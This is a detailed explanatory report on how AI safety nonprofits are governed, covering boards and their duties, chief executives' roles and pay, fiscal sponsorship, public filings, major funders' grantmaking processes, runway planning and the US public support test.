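# Executive directors, boards and leadership succession in AI safety nonprofits

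## Who runs a nonprofit, and who can dismiss the person in charge?

AI safety nonprofits work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and pay no profit to anyone. Most are small and young, and one or two founders still lead many of them. Each has a chief executive, the most senior employee, who runs it day to day, and a board, the group of people who hold legal control. The chief executive is usually better known to the public, but the board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, reviews their work and can dismiss them.

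AI safety nonprofits do different kinds of work. Research groups study how to make AI systems safe, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest. Evaluators such as METR test what new AI models can do and how they behave. Policy institutes such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy write proposals for governments. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, bring people into the field. Campaigns such as PauseAI try to persuade the public and legislators. Some groups do more than one kind of work. By 2023, MIRI had one team for research and another for explaining AI risk to outsiders. All of these groups need to operate through a legal entity, which limits what they can do. For instance, a US charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code risks its tax exemption if it intervenes in elections or lobbies substantially,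 which matters a lot to a campaign but hardly affects a research group.

### Nobody owns it

A company's shareholders can vote out its directors and sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors feel no pressure from any (Dent, 2014). The people a charity exists to help generally have no standing to sue its directors either. Lorman's legal guide *501(C)(3) Organizations* says this is why state attorneys general enforce directors' duties in the US.

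The board therefore controls the nonprofit. In California, for example, where many AI safety groups work, every nonprofit corporation must have a board, according to the state's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. The law requires only one director, though most charities have three or more. The board can hand management to an employee, a committee or an outside company, but it keeps "ultimate direction" of everything the corporation does, under the statute quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director*.

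The IRS's *EO Determinations CPE-GOVERNANCE* (2009), a training text for staff of the US tax authority, describes a similar division of labour. The board appoints the chief executive, oversees that person's work, and reviews and approves the mission, the annual budget, large transactions and pay. It is not expected to manage daily activity.

The board that appoints and oversees a nonprofit's chief executive can also dismiss them. Employment law and the chief executive's contract may make that slow or expensive, but the chief executive has no voters to appeal to and owns no shares in the organisation. In practice, the board is more often limited by how much it knows. In a 2007 survey by BoardSource, an American organisation that advises nonprofit boards, boards had 16 voting members on average and met for 16.5 hours a year, which gives them about two working days to judge a full-time leader.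 The IRS cites the survey but warns that the 2,152 respondents were not a statistical sample.

The procedure for setting pay is more definite. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the manual for the annual return of US nonprofits, describes a process in which board members with no stake in the matter compare the chief executive's pay with pay for similar jobs at similar organisations, approve it, and record their deliberations at the time. An employee who sits on the board and reports to the chief executive has a conflict of interest in this decision and should stay out of it.

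Usually nobody outside a nonprofit's board can dismiss it. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, most nonprofit boards are self-perpetuating, meaning the sitting members elect new members and re-elect old ones, and state laws generally let them vote for themselves. The founder or founding group normally picks the first board, so a founding chief executive may well answer to people he or she chose.

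Founders can instead choose a structure with voting members, as some nonprofits do. These members are a separate electorate with several of the rights of shareholders, including the right to sue board members. Other nonprofits have a designator, a person or organisation with the right to appoint one or more board members and often to remove them. A founder who holds that right can step down as chief executive and still decide who supervises their successor. Another organisation can also hold the right, an arrangement some funders find attractive.

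The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators. The Commission's main guidance for trustees, the usual British name for a charity's board members, is *The essential trustee*. The Commission can appoint or remove trustees when the charity is unable to, and it can open a statutory inquiry when money, reputation or beneficiaries are at serious risk. It cannot arbitrate in disputes between trustees, so if a board splits over whether to keep the founder and nobody has broken a legal duty, the trustees have to resolve the dispute themselves.

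### What board members owe

American lawyers commonly describe a board member's obligations as three duties: care, loyalty and obedience. The Charity Commission lists six for trustees. They cover much of the same ground, and the match is roughly this:

| US duty | What it means | Closest duties in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Act in good faith and as carefully as a sensible person would in that position | Use reasonable care and skill; manage resources responsibly |
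| Loyalty | Do what one reasonably believes is best for the organisation | Act in the charity's best interests |
| Obedience | Keep to the organisation's purposes and pursue its mission | Carry out the charity's purposes for the public benefit; comply with its governing document and the law |

The sixth British duty, to keep the charity accountable, has no obvious equivalent among the three American duties, though US filing rules serve some of the same purpose. Some American authorities list only two duties, care and loyalty. Massachusetts names these two in its guide for board members, and California codifies them in statute.

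Parts of the British guidance seem especially relevant to founder-led organisations. Trustees must not let dominant personalities sway their judgement, and those who simply defer to other people's opinions are failing in their duty. They may delegate to staff, with written limits, but should keep high-risk and unusual decisions for themselves. The Commission says explicitly that a charity's interests do not include preserving the institution for its own sake, and that trustees sometimes need to consider a merger, or spending everything and closing. A board that has just lost its chief executive may therefore consider whether to appoint another.

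The duty of loyalty is awkward in a small field, where a board member may also be a grantmaker, a colleague's former boss or a friend. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the person with the conflict withdraws from the discussion and the vote. The Charity Commission expects this of any trustee who stands to benefit, directly or indirectly. It also recognises conflicts of loyalty, where a trustee has no financial interest but has ties to, for example, another charity that does business with this one. If the risk to the decision is low, the other trustees may let that person take part. The IRS uses a narrower definition on its annual return, where a conflict of interest must involve a financial benefit. Sitting on the boards of two organisations with competing aims does not count.

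### Can the chief executive sit on the board?

In the US, a nonprofit's chief executive can be a voting member of its board. In the BoardSource survey, 14% of chief executives were voting members, and 4% were also the chair, the person who presides over the board. The IRS training text reports an Urban Institute study of more than 5,100 nonprofits, covering 2005, which concluded that a chief executive's membership makes a board less engaged and may weaken its oversight. The data were self-reported, and boards that were already less engaged may have been more likely to offer the chief executive a seat.

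In England and Wales, charity trustees are volunteers by default, and a charity can employ one only with legal permission. According to the Charity Commission's *Employing a trustee or connected person* (2025), the board can do so if the charity's governing document contains a clear power to employ trustees. Otherwise the charity must apply to the Commission, which will usually require the person to resign as a trustee. The risk is that a paid trustee will gain too much influence over the others, who then can't properly assess that person's work. The Commission considers this risk significantly higher if the trustee is the founder or the chair, or if the job is a senior one such as chief executive.

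A charity can make an employee a trustee more easily than it can employ a trustee. The appointment must be in the charity's best interests, and the governing document must not forbid it. The Commission sees the same dangers in both cases, and suggests that a knowledgeable employee could instead attend trustee meetings without a vote.

A founder who wants a salary from a London charity will normally have to give up their vote on its board, while a founder in California can have both. A founder on the board has only one vote among several and ought to leave the room when the others discuss the founder's pay, but also helps to choose the other members.

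### Titles

The American Bar Association's *Guidebook for Directors of Nonprofit Corporations* (2024) lists president, CEO, executive director and executive officer as titles for the person who oversees daily operations, and uses "chief executive" for all of them. "Director" is the word most likely to mislead, because in American nonprofit law a director is a board member, while an executive director is an employee who may or may not have a board seat. (MIRI, unusually, uses "director" only for people who have one.) A research director or a director of operations is normally just a manager.

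The title "president" is also ambiguous. It often means the chief executive, but in 2023 three different people served as MIRI's CEO, president and chair of the board. Boards go by different names too. In England and Wales, the members of whichever body has ultimate authority under a charity's governing document are legally its trustees, even if the charity calls them governors, directors or committee members. Readers need the governing document to find out who can dismiss whom, because titles alone don't show it.

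### Projects inside other organisations

Some groups that look like independent nonprofits have no legal board of their own. Setting up a charity takes time and paperwork, so a new project may begin under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations on the project's behalf, usually for a fee.

Northeastern University School of Law (2025) describes two common fiscal sponsorship arrangements. Under Model A, the comprehensive arrangement, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor and its staff become the sponsor's employees. The sponsor keeps all legal responsibility for the project and its people, according to the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*. Under Model C, the "pre-approved grant relationship", the project remains a separate organisation and the sponsor passes money to it as grants.

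The head of a Model A project may raise its money, hire its team and speak for it in public, but still be a mid-ranking employee of the sponsoring charity, whose chief executive and board can overrule or dismiss them. The project may have a board of advisers, but the IRS does not count people who cannot vote on governance as directors, whatever their title. The head of a Model C project runs a separate organisation and answers to its governing body, though the sponsor keeps discretion over the donations it holds.

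University centres resemble Model A projects in this respect. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has its own name, staff and donors, but it is part of the university. The head of such a centre is employed by the university, whose governing body has legal control. When the head leaves, the university decides who replaces them and whether the centre continues.

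### What outsiders can look up

The main public record on a US nonprofit is Form 990, its annual return to the IRS. An organisation must file the full form if it has gross receipts of $200,000 or more, or total assets of $500,000 or more, with exceptions for churches and some others. Smaller organisations can file a shorter version, and those that normally take in $50,000 or less need only send an electronic notice. The full form covers the organisation's finances and lists its board members, officers and best-paid employees with their pay. It also shows whether anyone outside the board can appoint board members, and whether any officers or board members are relatives or business partners of one another. Nonprofits must make their three most recent returns public, but they can withhold donors' names, so the form is a poor guide to who funds whom.

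According to the IRS's page *Form 990, Part VI*, tax law does not generally require the governance policies listed on the form, so an organisation that lacks one hasn't necessarily broken any rule. A nonprofit can also truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether every board member received the return before filing, even if none of them opened it, though it must then describe its review process or state that it has none.

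The number of independent board members reported on Form 990 is easy to misread. The IRS test mostly concerns money that members receive from the organisation through a salary, contractor fees above $10,000 or certain business deals. A donor whose gifts pay for most of the budget can therefore count as independent, and so can the chief executive's closest friend. Some boards would have fewer independent members than their returns show if the term excluded anyone who works for the organisation, funds it or has close ties to its chief executive.

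The British equivalent is the Charity Commission's register. Registered charities must keep their trustees' details up to date there and tell the Commission when they change their governing document. Those with income above £25,000, and all charitable incorporated organisations (a legal form designed for charities), must also file an annual report and accounts. Failing to file them is a criminal offence. The accounts must disclose payments to trustees, so an outsider can spot a founder who draws a salary and also votes on the board.

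Sponsored projects are mostly missing from these records. Donations to them appear as revenue on the sponsor's return, which may cover many projects. Returns are also slow to show a change of leadership. A US return is generally due four and a half months after the financial year ends, or later with an extension, so a chief executive who leaves in January can still be listed as the head on the newest public return well into the following year. The return also has no line for the reason a chief executive left.

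## What does the chief executive of an AI safety nonprofit do?

The chief executive runs the organisation between board meetings. The work has five main parts: deciding what the organisation should do, hiring and managing its staff, representing it to outsiders, keeping it within the law, and reporting to the board. Fundraising takes time away from all five. In a very small group one person may do everything, while in a larger one the chief executive mostly works through other managers.

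### Four job descriptions

Job adverts set out what employers want from a chief executive. Four recent ones describe quite different jobs.

*Chief Executive Officer* is a 2026 advert from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a UK charity that funds and carries out research on how AI systems cooperate. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which runs courses and helps start local groups, looked for a part-time executive director in late 2025. *Executive Director*, a 2026 advert on the American jobs site Idealist, is for the founding leader of a left-of-centre campaign group that did not yet have a public name. *We're hiring an Executive Director* is an advert from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, for the first head of its Youth AI Safety Institute.

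| Employer | What it asks for | Reports to | Decisions that need board approval | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | A new vision for the next five years, a wider base of funders, management of an executive team, compliance with UK charity law | Board of trustees | None named | £90,000–140,000 |
| ENAIS | Strategy, new programmes, fundraising | Board, in monthly calls | Major new programmes and significant expenses | €25–40 an hour for 20–25 hours a week |
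| New campaign group | A team built from nothing and a movement able to pass federal AI legislation between 2027 and 2030 | Board of directors | None named | $250,000–300,000 |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Enough technical knowledge to deal with AI companies as a peer, and the ability to bring people to agreement on standards | Chief executive of Common Sense Media | None named | Not stated |

These employers give the new leader very different amounts of control over strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation is willing to let its leader reconsider almost everything, including what "cooperative AI" means. The campaign group has already chosen its goal and deadline, so its leader mainly decides how to meet them. ENAIS promises "freedom to define and execute your strategic vision", but most of the job is designing new programmes, and the board must approve the major ones.

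Of the four adverts, only ENAIS's lists any decisions that need approval, and it gives no figure for a "significant" expense. The other three leaders will also face limits, because their boards keep legal control whatever the adverts leave out. The exact limits are more likely to be in the bylaws, a written delegation of authority or the employment contract, and a sensible candidate would ask to see these before accepting.

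Two of the six ENAIS board members worked on AIS Collab, the course programme that is the network's main activity. The new director would presumably oversee that programme while answering to two of the people who help run it. A third board member was the previous director. The head of the Youth AI Safety Institute will manage $20–25 million a year, more than most independent AI safety groups spend, but will report to another employee, much as a project leader inside a fiscal sponsor does.

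Job adverts are weak evidence of how chief executives spend their time. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists nine responsibilities and the campaign group lists twelve, but neither estimates how much time each one takes. Employers also write adverts to attract people, so they give more space to vision than to routine work such as payroll.

### The five parts of the job

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes a podcast, interviewed Beth Barnes, the chief executive of METR. The interview is one of the fullest accounts a leader has given of the job.

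METR does not plan far ahead. When the interviewer asked about priorities for the next couple of months, Barnes said even this was "pushing it", because nobody knew which new models would be out by then. Much of the strategy Barnes described was turning work down. METR would try out ways of overseeing AI companies but hoped somebody else would do the routine auditing, and it left campaigning to others. Barnes also wanted METR to spend less time reacting to companies' requests for tests and more time deciding for itself what companies ought to do.

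Barnes said that a shortage of technical staff had limited METR's growth more than a shortage of money. METR roughly matched the cash salaries at AI companies but had no shares to offer. Competitors also took candidates out to dinner and made offers that expired almost at once, and Barnes did not much want to recruit that way. Some fairly senior candidates went to companies because they wanted more senior mentors, when METR had hoped they would be the senior mentors. Barnes was also using the interview to recruit, which may be one reason hiring came up so much. Still, Barnes seems unlikely to have invented the problem, because describing it meant admitting that METR was losing candidates to other employers.

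Chief executives represent their organisations in different ways. In an interview that took more than four hours, Barnes described METR's role in policy as giving technical advice, such as whether a bill would reduce risk. METR also depends on good relations with the AI companies, which give it free use of their models. At the new campaign group, the director will speak to the media, appear at public events and travel four or five times a quarter.

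The legal side of the job depends on what the organisation does. The campaign group will have two linked entities, a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without the charity's limits but whose donors generally get no tax deduction. Its director will have to keep the money and activities of the two separate. Each corporation also needs a board, though the same people can sit on both, and the advert mentions only one. Oliver Habryka deals with different rules at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the internet forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. His interview for Complex Systems, *Bits and bricks*, ranges from reviving the forum to the city's building codes, which list plugging in a lamp as one of twelve permitted activities.

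A chief executive can delegate much of the paperwork. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, lists Malo Bourgon as the principal officer, but the chief financial officer signed it. The chief executive is still responsible to the board for making sure that someone competent does this work.

Reporting to the board affects all of a chief executive's other tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants its chief executive to report on performance, finances and the main risks. The campaign group's director will prepare the board's materials and attend its meetings. Boards meet rarely and learn most of what they know from these reports, so chief executives supply much of the evidence their boards use to judge them. ENAIS's former director is a partial safeguard, because someone who has done the job can ask better questions than most board members.

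### From five staff to sixty

A chief executive with about five staff has few people to delegate to. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, appears to have shrunk to roughly this size in 2024. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which reproduces figures from its tax returns, Redwood's spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. Almost all of its 2024 payroll went to three people: the chief executive, the chief scientist and a researcher who left in July. Redwood may have paid for more people's work outside payroll, since it spent another $2.2 million on other things. It listed a chief operating officer in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2024.

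METR is an example of an organisation with about 20 staff. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* puts its spending on pay in 2024 at about $4.1 million. The employees named on the return averaged nearly $190,000, which suggests a little over 20 full-time staff, or somewhat more if the others earned less. METR had a chief operating officer and policy staff as well as researchers. In the interview the following year, Barnes talked about salaries, recruitment and the search for a head of operations, and also discussed future experiments in detail. A chief executive at this size can apparently still take part in the research, though management leaves less time for it.

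In a larger organisation, the chief executive delegates even the management of researchers. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, planned to expand its technical staff from 15 to 30 and its teams from three to five. In *Head of Engineering (Research)*, it advertised for a manager to introduce systems for managing people and projects, and to handle important relationships with AI companies and government institutes. In a smaller group, the chief executive would probably handle those relationships. According to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, the organisation has four senior leaders and seven operations staff, two of whom work only on finance. With 30 technical staff, it would have more than 40 people before counting its other divisions.

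The Youth AI Safety Institute could be even larger. If it spent as much per employee as METR does, its budget would support 50 to 65 people, though it may spend much of that money on outside work instead. Its announcement gives equal weight to technical knowledge and the ability to convene people, which makes the chief executive's job largely one of meeting with outsiders.

Size can't explain all of these differences, because the organisations do different work. Following one chief executive's calendar as their organisation grew would be more informative.

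### When researchers become managers

Many AI safety groups exist to do research, and researchers often lead them. Marius Hobbhahn, who has a doctorate in machine learning, is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users. He also leads its evaluations team, according to the MATS profile *Marius Hobbhahn*.

Research is hard to combine with running an organisation because it takes long stretches of concentration and staff need prompt answers. A researcher who becomes chief executive may also have little experience of managing people.

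Status may make this worse. Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives too much prestige to researchers and prolific writers and too little to people who build organisations. He thinks talented organisers leave the field or never enter it as a result. Kidd acknowledged that he had a stake in the question as a founder and less evidence than he'd like, and he wrote the post with ChatGPT, so it is better read as an experienced leader's opinion than as a finding about the whole field.

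Several people disagreed in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*. One thought that founding an organisation already carried plenty of status, at least once it had some momentum. The same commenter thought the job was very hard, because founders must constantly make difficult judgements without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. Another commenter defended chief executives who stay close to research, arguing that they need a good understanding of where the field is going and that these organisations often produce research.

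That defence seems right about strategy and hiring researchers, because a general manager would struggle to judge whether an experiment is worth six months of work or whether a candidate would be a good researcher. It is much weaker for payroll, contracts or a dispute between two employees. A researcher can lead a research group without handling all of these personally, provided that somebody else has real authority to handle them.

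### Ways to divide the job

One remedy is to have two leaders. BlueDot Stories' podcast episode *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* introduces Kidd as co-executive director of MATS. Co-leaders can divide the work according to their strengths and cover for each other during illness or holidays. Because they can also disagree, the board should put in writing who decides what and who has the final say on shared decisions. Otherwise, it may struggle to tell which of them is responsible for a failure.

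A chief operating officer takes over much of the internal work while the chief executive stays in charge. At FAR.AI, Boston Nyer is chief operating officer, Adam Gleave is chief executive, Karl Berzins is president and Edward Yee is chief growth officer. This arrangement is easier for a board to supervise because Gleave still answers for everything. It works only if staff accept the chief operating officer's decisions. If they appeal each one to the chief executive, the organisation pays for a second manager without reducing the chief executive's workload.

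The researcher can instead give the top job to a manager, whose title may be managing director or simply chief executive. MIRI did something like this. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists Bourgon as chief operating officer from at least 2016 to 2022 and as chief executive from 2023. By then Nate Soares, a former executive director, was president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was head researcher. Bourgon also has help with the internal work from a deputy chief executive, who is also chief operating officer. The weak point is that Yudkowsky, MIRI's most prominent researcher, also chairs the board, which can dismiss Bourgon.

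METR has changed who holds the chief executive role. In July 2024, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), another podcast interview, introduced Barnes as co-founder and head of research. METR's return for that year listed Emma Abele as "CEO/COO" and Barnes as "CTO/CEO", which suggests that each was chief executive for part of 2024. By June 2025 Barnes was chief executive. An organisation that separates research leadership from management can therefore recombine them within about a year.

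Dividing the job also costs money. In 2022, Redwood paid its president, chief technology officer and chief operating officer about $274,000 each, a total of 6% of its spending. The same three salaries would have been 28% of its spending in 2024. A five-person group may need to buy a few hours of bookkeeping and legal help instead, or stay with a fiscal sponsor.

### Pay

Pay varies widely, even among well-known organisations. The table gives figures for 2024, without benefits. The figures for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, come from Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page that repackages tax data. That page lists zero total expenses against $10.2 million in revenue, so its figures are worth checking against the original tax return. The figures for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants on AI risk, come from ProPublica's *Future Of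 Life Institute*.

| Organisation | Chief executive's pay | Highest-paid other person listed | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Abele: $242,770; Barnes: $248,374 (both include pay from a related organisation) | $268,462, technical staff (on the same basis) | $8.2 million |
| MIRI | Bourgon: $241,531 | $599,970, chair and head researcher | $6.5 million |
| Redwood Research | Shlegeris: $272,164 | $314,922, chief scientist | $2.9 million |
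| Center for AI Safety | About $321,000 | About $213,000, policy lead | Not reliable |
| Future of Life Institute | Aguirre: $474,839 | $457,840, president (paid by a related organisation) | $17.4 million |

At METR, MIRI and Redwood, someone earned more than the chief executive. This makes sense where researchers could earn more elsewhere than managers could, though it would look odd in most companies. It can make supervision awkward, because the chief executive may have to manage someone the organisation finds harder to replace than them.

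Pay has also changed fast. MIRI paid its executive director $70,000 in 2017. It paid its chief executive $149,883 in 2023 and 61% more in 2024. The Future of Life Institute reported no spending on salaries in 2020. A board that relies on a pay survey from a few years ago could easily offer too little.

Boards usually set pay by comparing similar jobs, but here a board could defend almost any salary from $240,000 to $475,000 by picking the right row of the table. It would do better to choose the comparison group by budget, number of staff and type of work before looking at the salaries. Pay at AI companies matters if the chief executive is a researcher who could realistically work at one, and much less if the job is mainly administration. The board should also count benefits and money from related organisations. Barnes received $75,637 from one in 2024, so METR's own payments understate the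 total.

A small board may have few people left to set the pay of one of its own directors. Redwood's chief executive is also a director, and after another director left in August 2024, only two others remained to set his pay. One of them, Nathaniel Thomas, had been Redwood's chief executive in 2021 and was still on its payroll in 2023. MIRI's chair has the highest salary in the organisation and has to leave the room when the board discusses it.

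## How do chief executives raise money, and what power do funders have over them?

Most AI safety nonprofits have little to sell, so they depend on gifts and grants, and the chief executive does most of the fundraising. Most of the money comes from a few very rich people, usually through grantmakers, organisations whose staff look for promising work, investigate it and recommend how much to give. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest grantmaker.

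### Where the money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, has the most complete figures. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a website where people post projects and ask for donations.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Calls for particular kinds of work |
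| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | By email, though most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Open |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet running | $45 million | Open |
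| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Occasional calls |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | At least $7 million | $33 million | Open |

These numbers are rough because Manifund counts some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has announced plans but no list of AI safety grants. If the estimates are about right, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. Its share is falling although its giving has more than doubled, because several other funders are growing faster from almost nothing.

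Several grantmakers distribute money from the same few donors. Coefficient mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, other donors provided just over $200 million, roughly a fifth of what it directed that year across all causes. Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, paid for the rest. Both also give through Lightcone Commons. A chief executive whom Coefficient turns down can therefore still seek Moskovitz's money through SFF or Lightcone Commons, which use different judges. But if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, several of these funders would have less to give at the same time.

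Funders can also close for reasons unrelated to their grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was once an obvious place for small new projects to apply, and gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024. Its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF*, its part-time managers thought they had more useful things to do. Some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, also created legal risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) The Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time employee, has replaced the LTFF.

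Small donors matter much less. In the first ten months of 2026, Manifund passed on about $7 million through its website to about 167 projects, and not all of that came from small donors. The average project received about $42,000, which would pay an employee earning $200,000 a year for about eleven weeks.

The big change in funding may come from people who work at AI companies. Share listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and others could bring tens of billions of dollars to causes that effective altruists favour, according to The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. Companies also give directly. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

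Funders that accept general applications at any time account for only about 8% of the money expected in 2026. For most of the rest, a nonprofit has to fit a particular call for proposals or wait for a grantmaker to get in touch. Fundraising therefore depends partly on being known to grantmakers, and chief executives attend some conferences and coffee meetings for that reason.

### From first conversation to renewal

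Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a typical grant into five stages. First, a staff member called the investigator finds a group, talks to its leader and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree that the group looks promising, the second stage begins, and the investigator asks about the planned work, the obstacles, and what the group would do with a larger or smaller sum. This stage takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. A complex or multi-year grant usually takes four to six months.

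The investigator then writes up the case, and managers decide whether to approve the grant, often within a week or two. In the fourth stage Coefficient recommends the grant to whichever body will legally pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does its own vetting. Over 99.5% of grants that pass the third stage are paid. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 40 for one abroad.

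After paying a grant, Coefficient requires no written reports by default. The investigator typically gets in touch every six months for a call or a short form. As the grant runs out, Coefficient investigates again, this time looking more closely at what the group has achieved.

Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes renewals in more detail, though for a programme unrelated to AI. Grants there normally last two years, and staff aim to start the renewal investigation at least three months before the end. If they decide not to renew, they often give an exit grant of one more year's funding at the same level, but they don't guarantee it. Three months isn't much time if the investigation could take six, so the leader of an AI safety group would do well to ask whether similar terms apply.

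Coefficient has since become faster at approving grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, however, and most chief executives can expect a longer wait.

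SFF instead runs funding rounds. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and it published recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. To get money to applicants sooner, about 40 people can each approve "speculation grants" from budgets of $400,000–500,000. Lightcone Commons, which hopes to run a round every month, uses a version of SFF's method in which evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator.

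The fastest grants are small. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. An organisation that spends $4 million a year would need 200 maximum-size grants to cover its costs.

### How long the money lasts

Runway is how long an organisation can keep operating on the money it already has. If a group has 20 people and each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, it spends $4 million a year, or about $333,000 a month. With $3 million in the bank, it has nine months of runway.

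Suppose its main funder takes four months to decide. The next application must go in no later than five months from now, when $1.33 million is left. Even that assumes that the funder says yes, pays on the day of the decision and gives the full amount. The deadline moves forward quickly once the chief executive allows for anything else:

| What the chief executive allows for | Latest time to apply |
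|---|---|
| A four-month decision | 5 months from now |
| The above, plus three weeks for payment | A little over 4 months from now |
| The above, plus two months' costs kept back for an orderly closure | A little over 2 months from now |
| The above, plus a second four-month application if the first one fails | Nearly 2 months ago |

A nine-month runway is therefore too short to try funders one after another. To do that, the group would need nearly eleven months of cash, about $3.6 million. Otherwise it could apply to several funders at once, as most sensible chief executives would anyway. Cutting costs late would only partly help. If the group dismissed half its staff after five months, the remaining money would last eight months instead of four, ignoring severance pay, but the group would then be asking funders to support a plan it no longer had the staff to carry out.

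### The public support test

American charities have a legal reason to find more than one donor. A 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation, and private foundations face stricter rules. Many nonprofits qualify as public charities by showing that enough of their money comes from the public. The IRS instructions for the 2025 return set the main threshold at one third of total support over five years. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the total. Related donors, such as a married couple, share one 2% limit.

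Suppose a nonprofit has received $25 million over five years, with $20 million from one private foundation and $5 million from small donors. Only $500,000 of the foundation's money, or 2% of the $25 million, counts as public support. The small donations count in full, provided that nobody gave more than $500,000. Public support is therefore $5.5 million, or 22% of the total, and the nonprofit fails the one-third test.

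A charity that receives $20 million from one foundation and $5 million from small donors would need about $4.1 million more from small donors to pass the one-third public support test. Splitting the $20 million equally among several unrelated foundations would raise public support slowly, because each additional foundation adds at most $500,000 to the amount that counts as public. Four foundations giving $5 million each would bring public support to 28%, and it would take seven to get past a third.

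A nonprofit that fails the first test can still keep its public charity status if it has at least 10% public support and its circumstances show that it is publicly supported in nature. It has to make that case on its return. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* uses the example of a charity at 15%, so one at 22% has a reasonable case. A nonprofit that fails both tests keeps its tax exemption but becomes a private foundation, according to Baker Tilly's *How to retain public charity status*.

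The result also depends on which organisation makes the payment. Grants from publicly supported charities are exempt from the 2% cap, and Coefficient sometimes arranges payment through one, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If the $20 million had come that way, all of it could have counted, raising public support from 22% to 100% even though the same funder chose the grant. A group can therefore depend almost wholly on one funder's decisions and still pass the public support test easily. A tax adviser should confirm this in each case, since money that a donor earmarked for the nonprofit in advance may not be exempt.

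New organisations don't have to meet the test in their first five years, though the IRS advises them to do the calculation for themselves. Charities may also leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation. These are large, unexpected gifts from people without a close connection to the charity. A main funder's third renewal probably wouldn't qualify, because the charity would have expected it.

### Does the funder supervise the chief executive better than the board does?

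There is a good argument that a funder oversees a chief executive more effectively than the board does, at least in a small group with one main funder. A single Coefficient investigation takes up more of a grantee's time than the average board in the BoardSource survey spent in meetings all year, and an experienced person leads it, asking hard questions about plans and results. The funder is also more independent of the founder, who may have chosen the board. A funder with doubts can decline to renew the grant without having to win a vote or organise a dismissal.

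A funder can also change a chief executive's job by paying for rapid growth. Coefficient encourages grantees it rates highly to propose bigger budgets, and in 2026 its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The annual amount would be at least twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. A chief executive who accepts such a grant will soon run a very different organisation, with costs that few other funders could take over.

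Funders see less than this suggests. Manifund counts 43 people working on grants in Coefficient's AI teams, so $1 billion a year comes to about $23 million each. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for those teams, says a new hire is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people. Nobody with that workload can follow each grantee closely. Between investigations, the funder may get two phone calls a year. Like the board, it hears mainly from the chief executive, but a board can ask to see any record and talk to any employee if it makes the effort.

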